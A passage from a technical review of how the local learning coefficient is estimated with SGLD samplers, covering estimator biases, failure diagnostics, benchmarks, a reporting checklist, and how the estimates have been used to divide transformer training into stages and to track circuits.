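| γ/10,000 | 10⁶, 10⁴, 100 | 1.495 | 1.5 |

Each tenfold cut in γ adds 0.25 to the estimate until no directions are left to count. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a similar pattern in a real network. With the trained model held fixed, the estimate varied log-linearly with γ at each of several step sizes. Curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude would be enough to produce this pattern. The paper correctly concludes that estimates are comparable only at identical settings, but identical settings don't remove the bias. If training raises a direction's curvature so that x goes from 0.01 to 100, the estimate rises by about 0.49 while λ stays the same.

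Many weak directions can also outweigh a few strong ones in the estimate. A million directions at x = 0.01 add about 4,950 to it. When every x is small, the formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, so the sampler measures only average curvature and uses more compute than necessary to do so.

If γ is tiny, the draws can travel far along the flat directions, to places where the loss no longer looks like a bowl or where a different solution begins. The theory doesn't give a lower limit for γ. Lau and colleagues replaced a hard boundary around w\* with the Gaussian pull for convenience, and they only conjecture that the coefficient is still λ for suitable γ.

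Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, found what looks like the same bias when fitting polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to inputs from a short interval. Fitting a polynomial is a regular problem, so λ should be about half the degree, but his estimates were lower, and lower still for narrower intervals. Two polynomials that agree on any interval are identical, so restricting the interval doesn't make the model singular, contrary to his suggestion that different polynomials could agree on it. The interval does change the curvature, however. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x²⁰ has about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the curvature of the constant term, which is too small to affect any practical chain. He also used only 500 data points, too few to determine all the coefficients at the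 higher degrees.

### How failures show

| Failure | Sign | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Chain diverges | Spikes in the loss, estimates above half the parameter count, overflow | Smaller steps, more of them |
| Chain has not settled | Loss still creeping up, or an estimate near zero | Longer chain |
| Draws wander far from w\* | Parameters move by more than their own size, predictions change | Larger γ |
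| Draws only reproduce the prior | Same spread of draws with the loss gradient switched off | Smaller γ or larger β |
| Checkpoint is not near a minimum | Draws with lower loss than w\*, negative estimate | A later checkpoint |
| Estimate depends on the settings | Curve over training changes shape when γ or η changes | None; report the range |

It is easy to miss that a chain has wandered away from the checkpoint, because the loss can level off at a high value and look settled. Weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs are often around 0.03 in size, so a prior with γ = 100, which allows a spread of 0.1, can let unconstrained weights move by about three times their size. Ji and colleagues found that standard chains leave the region where predictions are preserved in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Comparing the predictions of a few draws with those of the checkpoint takes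 minutes and should be routine.

Negative estimates arise because a chain that starts on a slope can move downhill. Suppose the loss has slope g and no curvature in some direction. The loss gradient then shifts the average draw by −nβg/γ, and the direction contributes −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. With nβ = 72,400, γ = 1 and a slope of only 0.0001, that contribution is −52, enough to turn an estimate of 36 into −16. A chain too short to settle would show only part of the effect. Positive estimates are also suspect, since the same slope could turn a true count of 88 at a mid-training checkpoint into an estimate of 36. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* interprets the estimate as a learning coefficient only near a local minimum, and most checkpoints in a training run have not been shown to be near one.

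All the checkpoints in a comparison have to use the same settings, which will suit some checkpoints badly. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues tuned once per set of runs and then removed negative and diverging estimates by hand. They say these were too rare to change the curves. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a more careful routine of searching for settings that are stable at every checkpoint and inspecting the loss along every chain. It leaves open how best to tune the settings.

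### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks are the main test case because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi worked out their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 hidden layers and widths up to 3,000. They ran about 100 networks in most classes and 54 in the largest. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across the whole size range, both at the exact solution and at a minimum that SGD had found. The step size had to be 25 times smaller for the largest class than for the smallest.

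This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the test was easier than estimating the coefficient of a language model would be. The training outputs came from the true network with no noise added, so the loss at the exact solution was zero on every batch and the baseline had no sampling error. The comparison value was also slightly imperfect, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best solutions, and a randomly generated solution may have a larger one.

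Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed the second problem by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. They built "special" solutions, which are the most degenerate, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. They built "generic" solutions, which are typically less degenerate, only up to about 10,000 parameters because the calculation is so laborious. They ran five samplers on this benchmark. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero, but for plain SGLD a substantial share of the chains diverged at that step size. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning and a variant modelled on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had less scatter. They also put pairs of networks in the correct order more often, which is what matters for following a coefficient over training.

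Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp variant to the Adam variant because its failures are easier to see. When its steps are too large, the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count. The Adam variant's estimates degrade gradually, without this warning sign. They saw the same advantage over plain SGLD in the attention heads of a four-layer transformer, where no true value is available for comparison. When the steps were too large, the RMSProp chains overflowed, whereas plain SGLD could return a believable wrong number. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSProp better than plain SGLD. It used deep linear networks to choose sampler settings, based on how well they reproduced the known coefficients, and others could copy this method.

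In the benchmark, plain SGLD's estimates of λ were accurate at generic solutions but too low at special ones, while the two adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at generic solutions. If training moves a network from a less degenerate solution to a more degenerate one, either bias would make λ appear to fall more than it did.

Nobody has explained why this estimation method works. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly with distance from the solution. The known convergence proofs for SGLD do not cover such gradients, and a theorem shows that the basic full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges if left to run. Short chains evidently stay where the loss is well behaved. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that a central open issue is what determines the region a chain effectively explores.

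Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best solutions. This rule fails for the earlier example, w₁²w₂⁴. Only one direction leads away from a typical point on its cross, so the rule would give 1/2, but λ at the centre is 1/4. A sampler could pass every test on linear networks and still handle points like this centre badly.

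Small errors remain even in easy cases. Lakkapragada estimated λ for two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and a middle layer of width r, where theory gives 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r² plus a constant, so both coefficients were about 13% or 14% too low. The curve had the right shape, so the estimates are good enough for comparing networks but not for quoting absolute values.

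### Compressibility as an outside check

For a large transformer, there is no known value of λ to check an estimate against. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for a second quantity that should agree with λ. Suppose a sender transmits a dataset of n examples by first describing a model and then using that model to encode the data. A rough description of the model is short but makes the encoded data longer. The best compromise describes the model to within a loss tolerance of about 1/n. Specifying a region of that tolerance takes about λ log n units of information, the same penalty as in the free energy formula. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists whose total length exceeds the ideal by this amount, plus smaller terms. With λ = 36 and n = 10⁶, the excess is about 497 natural units, or 718 bits.

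A network with a lower local learning coefficient (λ) should tolerate more compression before its loss rises by a given amount. This has been tested on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. The compression methods included quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces a large matrix with a product of thinner ones. Models with higher estimates of λ were generally harder to compress. For quantization, the relation between the estimate and the number of bits was linear over a large part of training.

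This is the best evidence so far that the estimates measure a real property of models of that size, but it is weaker evidence that they equal λ. Rounding the parameters is itself a small perturbation, and the SGLD estimate is based on the average increase in loss from small perturbations, so ordinary curvature could make the two agree even if the estimator missed every subtler form of degeneracy. The theorem also concerns an ideal code and assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

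*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reported a contrary result in small networks that add numbers modulo a prime, using a training regime where the experimenter can tune how compressible the final network is. The estimated coefficient showed no relationship with compressibility, despite the paper's prediction that it would. Either the link depends on the type of network and compression, or one of the estimates was poor. Nobody has yet rerun the comparison with the better samplers to find out.

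### Exact values and bounds from 2026

Exact answers are now available for very small models, including ones with the kinds of degeneracy missing from linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that finds λ for any polynomial loss in two parameters and always finishes. The algorithm uses the Newton polygon, which is drawn by plotting each term of the polynomial as a point whose coordinates are its two exponents, shading everything above and to the right of each point, and filling in any dents. If the diagonal enters the shaded area at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ.

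For w₁²w₂⁴ the only point is (2, 4), the diagonal enters at (4, 4), and λ = 1/4. For w₁² + w₂² the points are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the diagonal crosses the line between them at (1, 1), and λ = 1. The picture can give the wrong value if the variables are poorly chosen. The expansion of (u + v)² contains u² and v², so the picture gives 1, but the correct value is 1/2. Changing variables to s = u + v fixes this, because it leaves the single term s² and moves the entry point to (2, 2). Finding the right change of variables is the hard part, and older methods could keep refining it without ever finishing. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify the cases where that happens and treat them separately. They offer the results as ground truth for calibrating samplers, and their algorithm is also faster than sampling for shallow models.

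Upper bounds are known for somewhat larger networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives them for networks with one hidden layer and smooth units, at certain highly degenerate solutions. For the squaring unit b(ax)² with a correct output of zero, the bound is 1/4, which is the exact value. The bounds match the known coefficients when the network has a single input, but they can be too high when it has two or more. An estimate well above the bound would still prove a sampling error, so the bound is an easy check for any network that meets the conditions.

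### Checklist for a reported estimate

1. Name the checkpoint and give evidence that it is near a minimum, such as the size of the gradient over the full dataset.
2. State n, β, γ, the sampler, its step size, batch size, chain length, burn-in and number of chains. Leaving out any of them makes the number impossible to reproduce.
3. Show the loss along the chains for every checkpoint in the comparison, and say how many chains you discarded and why.
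4. Confirm that the estimate lies between zero and half the parameter count, and below any bound known for the architecture.
5. Report how far the draws moved and how much the predictions changed, next to the same figures with the loss gradient switched off.
6. Repeat with other random seeds, and compare the scatter with the change you want to report.
7. Vary γ, the step size and the chain length at least threefold each way, and check that the order of the checkpoints survives.
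8. Run the same sampler, tuned in the same way, on a deep linear network of similar size, and give the error against the known coefficient.
9. Compute the curvature formula or a compression measure for the same checkpoints, so that readers can see whether the sampler adds anything.
10. Unless a true value is available, claim only differences between estimates made at identical settings.

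## How to divide a training run into stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at successive checkpoints during training and used the flat places in the resulting curve as boundaries between developmental stages. They did this for two small transformers, one trained on text and one on regression problems, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched each stage. The method can be used without knowing in advance what a network will learn, but researchers still have to work out afterwards what happened in each stage.

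### From estimates to boundaries

1. Save checkpoints throughout the run. For the language model, most of the analysis used one every 100 steps. For the regression model, there were 190 in all, 100 spaced evenly and 90 closer together early on.
2. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint with the same sampler settings. Hoogland and colleagues also restart the random number generator from the same seed each time, so that every checkpoint meets the same batches and the same noise. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.
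3. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats neighbouring points as related and averages out some of the noise.
4. Compute the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of training time, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.
5. Put a boundary wherever the slope is zero. If the curve only pauses during a longer rise or fall, the slope may never quite reach zero. In that case, a boundary goes where the slope is locally smallest, provided it is below a tolerance that the analyst sets.
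6. Look for changes in behaviour and structure that coincide with the stages.

### A language model with three million parameters

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads, 3.36 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of ordinary text. Training took about 6 GPU hours, and estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200.

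| Stage | Steps | Change in estimated LLC | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | Common short sequences, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | No clear match |

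In LM1, the model learned bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with the bigram frequencies in the training data and found that the mismatch was smallest near step 900, when it was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Until then, deleting the model's information about token positions barely changed the loss, but afterwards it raised the loss.

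The model learned common sequences of three and four tokens during LM2. To separate this from a general improvement in using context, Hoogland and colleagues divided the loss on ordinary text by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences, at the same position. The ratio rose sharply. Some second-layer heads also began to use the output of first-layer heads, well before any of them showed its final attention pattern.

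The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, forms during LM3 and LM4. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token throughout both stages. During LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token. The model also became better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, the usual sign that it is learning from context. The small fall in the estimate during LM3 remains unexplained, though Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may come from interaction between heads.

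### A regression model whose coefficient falls

The regression model is much smaller, with 51,717 parameters. Each training sequence has a new hidden list of four numbers, t, and the model sees up to eight examples. Each example pairs an input x, also four numbers, with an answer y, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in t and x, plus noise. The model has to predict each answer from the examples before it. Because t is new for every sequence, the model can't memorise it and has to work it out from those examples.

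| Stage | Steps | Change in estimated LLC | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | Predictions close to zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | Worse on unusually large inputs, weights near the output go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | More weights go to zero, also in earlier layers |
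| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | No clear match |

During LR3 and LR4, the estimate fell by about a third of its earlier rise, while predictions on typical sequences kept improving. Hoogland and colleagues interpret this fall as the model becoming simpler. The weights that went to zero belong to layer normalization, a step that rescales each position's list of numbers and multiplies every entry by a learned weight. If an entry's weight is zero, the next layer's weights that act on that entry may no longer affect the output, and each fully used parameter that becomes free to vary lowers λ by 1/2.

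How much this lowers λ depends on where it happens. In front of the first attention layer, each entry feeds 192 weights, which all become free if the entry disappears. At the output, the prediction uses only one weight per entry, so the loss depends on a product of two weights. Such a product contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, as the earlier example a²b² shows. Any reduction at the output must therefore come from earlier parameters that write to entries the output no longer uses. The timing roughly fits this count. The weights near the output went to zero first, and λ fell more in LR4, when the weights in front of the first attention layer also went to zero.

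The learning rate may also have contributed. It rose steadily for the first 250,000 steps, which covered LR3 and most of LR4, and then declined. It was falling in LR5, when the estimate rose slightly again. In the image classifiers of Lau and colleagues, higher learning rates went with lower estimates. A run at a constant learning rate would help separate the two explanations. The language model trained at a constant rate, so the schedule cannot explain the small fall in its estimate in LM3.

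Bayesian theory doesn't predict this order of events. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ at every sample size, so the theory gives no reason for training to visit the higher-λ solution first. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of network development explains the stages in which λ falls. They also point out that their argument about freed parameters requires weights of exactly zero, but the trained network's weights are only small.

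### Repeat runs and a comparison with curvature

Hoogland and colleagues trained both models with five seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the order of the data. All five regression runs showed the same five stages, with very little variation. The first four stages appeared in every language run, but the fifth, LM5, split further in three of them. The shape of the curve is therefore reproducible for a given architecture and dataset, except late in training.

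In a one-layer language model, as in the two-layer model, predictions were closest to bigram statistics at step 900, when the model also began to use positions. But its estimated local learning coefficient rose until step 400 and then fell until step 900, so step 900 was its second stage boundary, not the first as in the two-layer model. Either the same change in behaviour can happen while the estimate is rising or falling, or the sampler settings, which differed between the two models, affected the curve.

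For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two measures based on the Hessian: its trace, the sum of the curvature in all directions, and its largest eigenvalue, the largest curvature in any direction. Both rose with the LLC early in LR2 but began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, until curvature began to rise near step 120,000. By the team's count, the Hessian measures missed three of the four boundaries.

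The estimate takes more compute than the trace and evidently measures something different, but the two would disagree even in a perfectly bowl-shaped valley. By the formula given earlier for a bowl, at the settings used here, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.42 to the estimate and 1 to the trace, while a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.50 to the estimate and 100 to the trace. So the comparison does not show that the sampler detected the subtler kinds of degeneracy that second derivatives miss.

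Counting missed boundaries also assumes that the LLC boundaries are correct. The downturn in curvature at step 20,000 matches none of them, but it is close to a change in behaviour around step 23,000, when the model stopped improving at using the later examples in a sequence and its predictions for extremely large inputs began to move toward zero. If the team had drawn boundaries from the curvature and then looked for matching changes, these two changes would have been good candidates.

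Two of the regression model's boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are also clearly visible in the loss curve. At those steps, the LLC adds little to what the training program already records. The LLC is more useful for the language model, because that model's boundaries are harder to see in its loss.

### Structure that appears and then fades

A network may acquire an ability in one stage and lose it in a later one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on similar regression problems, but drew the hidden list t from a fixed set of M possibilities instead of making a new one each time.

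When t comes from a fixed set of M values, a network can succeed in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates t from the examples alone and works equally well for new values of t. It can also memorise the M values and identify which of them fit the examples.

Suppose t is a single number that is always 1 or −1 in training, and the network has seen one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5. With the noise variance that Carroll and colleagues used, 0.125, ridge regression estimates t as 0.5/1.125, or 0.44. The specialised solution estimates it as 0.999, because y = 0.5 is far more likely if t is 1 than if it is −1. The specialised estimate is better on the training problems but poor on a later test with t = 0.5.

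When M was very small, the networks went straight to the specialised solution. With M between 16 and 128, they first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Their loss on new values of t fell and then rose, although specialising reduces the loss on the training problems. With M of 362 or more, the networks settled near ridge regression.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by the trade-off between loss and λ in the free energy formula. In their account, ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower λ than the specialised solution. As M grows, the specialised solution's loss advantage should shrink and its λ should increase, so it should replace ridge regression later in training.

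Their measurements partly support this. Among networks that ended up specialised, the estimated LLC rose with M, and it passed the ridge value at about the M where the detours began. Above M = 32 it stopped rising, which surprised them, so for larger M the explanation depends on the shrinking advantage in loss. All these estimates come from fully trained networks, so the ridge value was measured on networks that finished at ridge regression, and a network that only passes near it might have a different LLC. The theory also predicts that every network will eventually specialise, but those with large M never did. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this is because they have too little capacity, because training was too short, or because gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference here.

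### How much the boundaries depend on the analyst

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that can move a stage boundary: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of ordinary or logarithmic time, and the tolerance for a near-zero slope. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

Some boundaries are more sensitive than others to the smoothing, tolerance and time scale. The two runs have eight internal boundaries in total. At four of these (steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model), the curve changes direction. The slope there is zero in both ordinary and logarithmic time, so these boundaries depend mainly on the smoothing. At the other four (steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model, and 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression model), the curve only slows before continuing in the same direction.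 These boundaries may depend on the tolerance and time scale.

The choice between ordinary and logarithmic time can greatly change how a run is divided. The language model's estimate rose by about 4 per 1,000 steps during LM2 and by about 1 per 1,000 during LM4, but in logarithmic time the rise was slightly steeper during LM4. An analyst who used ordinary time with a tolerance of 2 per 1,000 steps would treat most of the run after step 6,500 as one plateau.

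Some of the changes are also small compared with the sampling error. For the regression model, estimates repeated with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is larger than the rise of 3.56 in LR5. Using the same seed at every checkpoint cancels part of this error when checkpoints are compared, so 4.2 is only a rough guide, but there is little reason to look for a meaning in LR5.

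Most of the checkpoints are also not at a local minimum, which is the problem raised earlier. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this but say that the estimates are stable if the sampler stays close enough to the checkpoint. They speculate that the sampler may be measuring the LLC of some other function that does have a critical point there. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, since a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint would make almost any estimate stable.

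In the language model, the sampler also did not stay close to the checkpoint in any practical sense. The five changes add up to 57.7 and nβ was 21.7, so the excess loss of the draws grew by 57.7/21.7, or about 2.7, between the start and end of training. For comparison, guessing evenly among all 5,000 tokens would give a loss of 8.5. An extra loss of 2.7 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about one fourteenth of what it is at the checkpoint, so networks with that much extra loss have lost much of what training achieved.

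The language curve therefore measures how badly a fairly large random disturbance damages the network's predictions, and gives little information about the exponent in the limit of small tolerance. It may still reveal real changes, since a network that depends on more finely adjusted parts is easier to disrupt. But arguments that rely on exact properties of λ, such as its invariance under a change of parameters, do not automatically apply to this curve.

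### Metrics chosen after the boundaries

The evidence that the stages are meaningful comes from matching them to changes in the network's behaviour and structure. This is the easiest part of the method to get wrong, because a network changes in many ways during training, and someone who already knows where the boundaries are can keep trying metrics until some fit. Hoogland and colleagues say that their lists of changes are not exhaustive and that some changes may be too small to affect the LLC. Both caveats are reasonable, but they mean that a stage with no known change doesn't count against the method, and neither does a change with no boundary.

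A change that happens during a stage is very weak evidence, because the stages cover the whole run and every change falls in one of them. A change at a boundary is better evidence, but some changes will match a boundary by luck. Suppose a metric counts as a match if its turning point is within 10% of a boundary. On a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000, the windows around the language model's four internal boundaries cover about 13% of the run. If an analyst tries ten unrelated metrics, each with one turning point at a random place on that scale, the chance of at least one match is about 75%.

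The boundary at step 900 has the best support. At that step, the model matches bigram statistics most closely, first uses positions, and starts to improve on longer sequences. These changes are not independent, since a model that begins to use more than the current token will show all three at once. By contrast, the previous-token heads develop throughout LM3 and LM4, so they give no particular reason to put a boundary at step 8,500.

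Researchers can address this problem by choosing the metrics, and how close a match has to be, before computing the LLC curve. They can also test the method on networks whose mechanisms are already known from other work.

### Coincidence and cause

The claims about these experiments have changed. The first version of the full study, from February 2024, was titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. An accompanying post, *Stagewise development in neural networks*, presented the stages as discrete, interpretable and discoverable without knowledge of the model or data. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a workshop paper on the language model by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, made a similar claim. A later version of the full study claimed in its title that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The August 2025 version replaced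 "drives" with "and", and the published abstract of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025) calls the evidence "suggestive".

The new title fits the evidence better. In the experiments, some changes in the network happen at roughly the same time as changes in the estimated LLC. The estimate is computed from the parameters, so the formation of an attention head could change it even if degeneracy didn't cause the head to form. Degeneracy could also steer training towards certain structures, or a third factor such as the learning rate could affect both. Any of these three explanations would account for the shared timing. To show that degeneracy drives development, researchers would have to change the degeneracy while keeping the data and the initial function the same, and see whether the later stages change. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question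 to future work.

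## How to check that a change in the coefficient is a change in the computation

To show that a change in the local learning coefficient (LLC) reflects a change in a network's computation, researchers have to establish the computation by other means and show that the LLC estimate stays constant when the computation does. The stages of the small transformers don't meet this standard, because nobody knew in advance when their computation would change.

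Nearly everything in a network drifts during training. For example, weights grow, predictions sharpen and the loss falls. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of values agree in order, on a scale from −1 to 1, so any two quantities that both rise steadily have a rank correlation of 1, whatever causes them to rise. Comparing the changes between neighbouring checkpoints is a better test. A stronger test also repeats that comparison with a mismatched pair, such as the estimate for one component and the role of another. If the mismatched pair fits equally well, the original match came from the general drift.

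### Small autoencoders

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its inputs after passing them through a narrower layer. In the toy version used in this work, the narrow layer has two units and most inputs are zero most of the time. Each input's weights form an arrow in a plane, so you can read the solution from a plot. If there are more arrows than units, the network stores several inputs in overlapping directions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition.

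In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that the arrows settle into regular polygons and that training can move from one polygon to another. When this happens, the loss falls and the estimated LLC rises. They also proposed that each sudden change under gradient descent has a Bayesian counterpart, in which the posterior shifts between the same two regions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* calls this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The experiment meets the first requirement because the polygons are visible in the weights, but a rise at a transition doesn't show how the estimate behaves elsewhere.

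An informal re-test from 2026, the work of a single author, looked at both. It located transitions by the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how evenly the network uses its two hidden directions. Let p be the share of the first direction's strength (its singular value) in the total. Under the usual definition,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\right)$$

This is 2 when both directions are equally strong and 1 when only one is in use. In the transition of interest, it jumped from about 1.81 to 2.00. At 1.81, one direction is about 2.6 times as strong as the other, so the jump means the two directions became about equally strong, not that a new one appeared.

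Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, about 25% showed a plateau followed by a clean jump, and about 20% stayed in a worse solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. This agrees with Chen and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the jump comes late in training, when an estimate that rose steadily throughout would also be higher than at most random points. A comparison with the same moment in the runs that never jumped would have removed this doubt.

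When each input was zero only 30% of the time, the network kept exactly two inputs, one per hidden unit, and made no such transition. Yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much as it did at the standard setting, where each input is zero 70% of the time. The author took this to refute the claim that drift in the LLC follows circuit formation.

That conclusion is too strong, because a network that starts from random weights and ends up storing two inputs has also learned something. A fair test would measure the drift after the network has stored both inputs. Curvature may also explain part of the difference. An input present 70% of the time contributes 2.3 times as much to the curvature of the loss as one present 30% of the time, and greater curvature raises the estimate when the sampler settings are fixed. Still, someone who saw only the two LLC curves would have misidentified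 which run had the transition.

The re-test also showed that the network began to represent individual inputs around step 700, but the jump in rank came much later, and the LLC rose with that jump. The LLC estimate therefore followed a late rearrangement of the weights rather than the first appearance of the features. These results come from one person's unreviewed runs of a tiny network, and only about five of those runs contained the jump.

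### An agent whose strategies are known

Reinforcement learning offers another way to know what a network is doing, because researchers can describe an agent's strategy, or policy, exactly. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the agent moves around a square room of 121 cells and earns a reward for reaching a goal, and the reward shrinks with every step it takes. In some training episodes the goal is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. There are only 14,520 combinations of agent and goal position, so the team could exactly compute the regret, which is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. Regret takes the place of the loss.

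During training, the agent usually adopts three policies in turn. At first it goes up or left with equal probability, wherever the goal is. Then it takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the goal if the goal is on the way. Finally it goes straight to the goal. A program assigned each checkpoint to a policy by comparing the agent's action probabilities with those of an ideal version of each policy, so the labels didn't depend on the LLC.

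The team then estimated the LLC for 25 independently trained agents:

| Policy | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner | 126 | 47 |
| To the goal | 329 | 85 |

If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen agent that goes to the goal has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen agent that goes to the corner about 98% of the time. The estimates separate the first two policies about as well. This is the clearest link so far between the estimate and an independently known change. But regret drops sharply at the same moments, so these figures alone don't show that the LLC provides any information beyond what regret does.

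As a more demanding test for that purpose, the study estimated the LLC using only states in which the policies have identical regret, and reports that the estimate still showed the transition. If the goal is in the corner, for example, an agent that heads for the corner and one that heads for the goal both take a shortest path, so both have zero regret. A rise in the LLC on such states gives information that regret does not, as the third of the four tests requires.

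The team suggests that the estimate therefore captures a change in the algorithm and not only in performance. That is plausible, but agents with equal regret can behave differently. From a cell three columns to the right of the goal and three rows below it, there are 20 shortest paths, and two agents with no regret may take different ones. The estimate could reflect such a change in behaviour. Ruling this out would require restricting the comparison to states where the action probabilities agree.

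The evidence is mixed on whether the estimate stays steady when the computation doesn't change. While the agents went up or left at random, the estimate stayed close to 28. In the last phase, it fell gradually in every run although the policy hardly changed. The team interprets this fall as training moving to a simpler representation of the same policy, much like the stages in which the regression transformer's estimate fell. Nobody has examined the agents' circuits, so the estimate could equally have drifted without any change in the computation.

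A formula that doesn't use the LLC also gave the timing of the first transition. The corner policy replaced the random one after about −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ) training steps, where α is the share of episodes with a randomly placed goal and γ is the factor by which each step of an episode shrinks the reward. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, that is about 990 steps. The largest error was 9.1%, though the team fitted the formula to the same runs. For this small environment, the formula is closer to a law of growth than any LLC measurement has been, with training conditions in place of the load.

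### A bracket circuit in a billion-parameter model

We know the agents' policies but not the circuits behind them. Ji and colleagues started with the circuit instead, in Pythia-1B. They gave the model strings of nested brackets of four types and scored its predictions wherever the next token was a closing bracket. The correct closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open, so predicting it requires something like a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed.

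The fully trained model predicted the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. This understates its skill, because an opening bracket was also legal at 89% of those positions, and 77% of the errors were opening brackets. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 144 components across 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Ji and colleagues studied the computation by intervening on these components, without using the loss landscape. By removing and restoring components, they identified 26 that carry out the task in five stages: encoding the bracket, updating the stack, reading off the required type, turning that type into a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction. They then checked this account on new strings. Deleting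 the part of the components' outputs that represents the stack reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of equal size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

They measured every component at all 154 public checkpoints of the model's single training run, which gives 22,176 combinations. The causal measure was the ablation effect, or how far the model's predictions move when a component's output becomes zero. Two of the geometric measures matter most here:

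- The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures over all of a component's parameter directions, where curvature means how fast the model's own predictions change.
- The direction count comes from the formula given earlier for a bowl-shaped loss, in which each direction adds ½x/(1 + x). Ji and colleagues evaluate it at a high inverse temperature, so that many directions have a large x and add nearly ½. They call it the large-temperature count, and of the two it is closer to λ.

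### A trend that all components share

Across the whole run, the Fisher trace and the ablation effect of the same component had a median rank correlation of 0.59. When Ji and colleagues controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, it fell to 0.15, so most of the agreement between the curves was common drift. With the same controls, changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

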